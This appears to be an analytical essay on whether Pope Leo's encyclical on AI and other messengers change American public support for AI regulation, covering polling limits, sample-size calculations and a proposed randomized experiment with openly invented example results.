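The two polls are consistent with a small rise, a small fall or no change in Americans' worry about AI, so they don't show that the pope made people less worried. The answers in the first poll add up to 100% without a "don't know", while 12% chose that option in the second, according to the full results from Economist/YouGov (2026). Among people who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74% said "too quickly", 3 points more than in the first. That difference is well within the margin of about 5 points for comparing two polls of this size. The extra option probably also explains why independents seemed to change most, since about a fifth of them chose neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace".

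### How many people a warning reaches

A message can't persuade people who never hear it. In the week after the encyclical's release, 19% of American adults had never heard of Leo himself (Pew Research Center, 2026), including 9% of Catholics (Pew Research Center, *Most US Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*, 2026). Fewer people must have heard of his encyclical than of him, but no pollster appears to have published the figure. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) puts the letter at 43,000 words, so very few people will have read it through.

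The best substitute is *Laudato Si'*, which 29% of Americans had heard of within two weeks of its publication. Awareness did not spread much further, even among Catholics, the people most likely to be told about it. Gina Christian (2024) reports that only a third of 1,342 American Catholics polled in December 2023 had heard of the letter, more than eight years after Francis published it.

Leo's letter may have done better, because it spread widely online. New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026) reports that one of his posts on X had over 21 million views. But one person can account for several views, many viewers live outside the United States, and scrolling past a post counts the same as reading it.

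Suppose 29% of an audience hears a messenger's warning, and it persuades one in 20 of those listeners to support AI regulation, raising support among them from 50% to 55%. If support among the other 71% stays the same, support in the whole audience rises by 0.29 × 5, or 1.45 points. A typical national poll has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the pollster would probably report no change despite the effect on people who heard the warning.

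### Why polls can't settle it

Polling only the people who heard the message could mislead because, as with the interviews on *Laudato Si'*, they may have differed from everyone else beforehand. *War Room* listeners, for instance, chose the program partly because they already agreed with Bannon.

Many Republicans were also worried about AI before these messengers reached them, which leaves fewer minds to change. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Only 11% of Republicans were unsure, so a preacher who won over all of them would raise Republican agreement by 11 points.

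The 82% figure exaggerates how settled the matter is, because the statement combines a danger with a duty of Congress, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. A test of messengers should use questions on which people still disagree. In the same survey, 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 33% were opposed. In a May poll reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), about six in ten said the United States should act independently on AI rules. Only 22% of Americans agreed with YouGov's bluntest statement, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence.

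Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of Leo's letter. DHInsights' *Popes, presidents, and oligarchs* (2026) notes that Trump pulled out of an executive order on AI oversight in the same month that Leo published it. The Humans First letter also came out that month, and the quarrel over Iran was still recent. If Republican opinion had jumped in June, any of these could have been the reason.

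Campaigners most want these messengers to stop the parties from splitting over AI, but that effect is the hardest to see. Axios reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Suppose that Trump's enthusiasm would have cut Republican support for regulation from 60% to 50%, but that pastors and Bannon kept it at 60%. Pollsters would find 60% both times, as they would if none of them had any effect. No series of polls can tell these two cases apart, however large the samples, because the cases differ only in what would have happened without the messengers. Researchers need a comparison group that did not hear the messenger.

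### How many people a test needs

An experiment creates that group by deciding at random who hears what. The number of people it needs in each arm, meaning each group that gets the same treatment, is roughly

n = 2 × (a + b)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where:

- n is the number of people per arm.
- a is 1.96, which limits the chance of reporting an effect that does not exist to 5%.
- b is 0.84, which gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.
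- p is the share who support the policy, here about 0.5.
- d is the effect the researchers want to detect, here 5 points, or 0.05.

The result is about 1,570 people per arm, or 3,140 in total for a comparison of one speaker with none. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. To detect the 1.45-point change in a whole audience, a pollster would need more than 18,000 people in each of two polls, one before the message and one after.

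The important question is whether these messengers affect the parties differently, and answering it takes even more people. Suppose a speaker raises support by 7 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans. The study now needs four groups: Democrats and Republicans who learn who the speaker is, and Democrats and Republicans who do not. It measures the speaker's effect within each party and then compares the two effects, so the result carries the sampling error of all four groups. That doubles the number needed in each group, to about 3,140, and brings the total to about 12,500. Toscano and Stone's unusually large survey had half as many. A study with 1,500 people could easily miss the 5-point difference between the parties, and researchers might then report that the messenger worked equally well on both.

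### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers should vary the speaker and keep the text the same. They could do this without lying to participants by using the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Bannon, Johnnie Moore, Susan Rice and Geoffrey Hinton all signed. Everyone would read the same sentence. One group would see no name, and each of the others would learn that one of these people had signed. Comparing the groups would show whether Rice's name puts Republicans off and whether Bannon's drives Democrats away. Testing Pope Leo would require a different text, such as his call for oversight and at times a slower pace, shown with and without his name.

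After recording participants' opinions of the policy, the researchers should ask them whether they consider the speaker one of their own. Carpenter and Cruz's first conservative source failed because Republicans felt they had little in common with it, and an evangelical who has never heard of Johnnie Moore might react to him the same way.

Half the people in every group would then read a reply from a party leader. For Republicans the natural choice is Trump, whose November remarks against robust regulation could serve as the text. The climate experiments did not include such a reply. Adding one would also show whether the messenger's statement prevents the leader from swaying people. The table gives three invented sets of results for the share of Republicans who support the policy.

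| | No name, no reply | No name, Trump replies | Moore named, no reply | Moore named, Trump replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump cancels Moore's effect | 60% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Moore's effect survives | 60% | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Moore only prevents a loss | 60% | 50% | 60% | 58% |

In the last row, Moore's influence appears only after Trump replies, so researchers who left out the reply would miss that Moore had prevented most of the fall it would have caused. Telling these rows apart again means comparing two differences, so researchers would need about 12,500 Republicans to detect a 5-point gap for this one speaker. They could reduce that number by asking everyone's opinion beforehand and measuring how much each person changed. They would probably have to choose one or two speakers rather than test them all.

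Many Republicans already know what Trump thinks about AI, so some people in the groups that see no reply will already have heard one. That would make the reply's effect look smaller than it is.

The researchers should question the same people again about a month later, without repeating the statement, because the effect of a single message often fades. If a quarter of them dropped out, the study would need to start with about 16,700 people to finish with 12,500. One question should mention falling behind China, since Republican support for slowing AI seems to depend on it. Another could test whether the message makes people more willing to express a view publicly, rather than whether it changes their view, by telling a random half that other people in their area will see their answers, as in the Pittsburgh study of donations.

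Even a very good survey experiment would leave some doubt about how these messengers affect people in real life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on chatbots, explains that such studies may overstate persuasion because they pay people to attend to a message they would normally avoid, or understate it because they measure one exposure when real exposure can go on for weeks. Both points apply here, since a Republican who would never open an encyclical has to read part of it in a survey, and a churchgoer may hear the same pastor 50 times a year.

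The safety groups that already work with churches could run a more realistic test. A group planning to give a study guide on AI to several hundred congregations could randomly choose which get it this year and which get it next year, then survey both. People in the same church tend to think alike, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. The sample therefore has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people surveyed per church and r is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between churches. With 30 people per church and an r of 0.05, the factor is 2.45, and each arm would need about 3,850 people, or roughly 130 churches.
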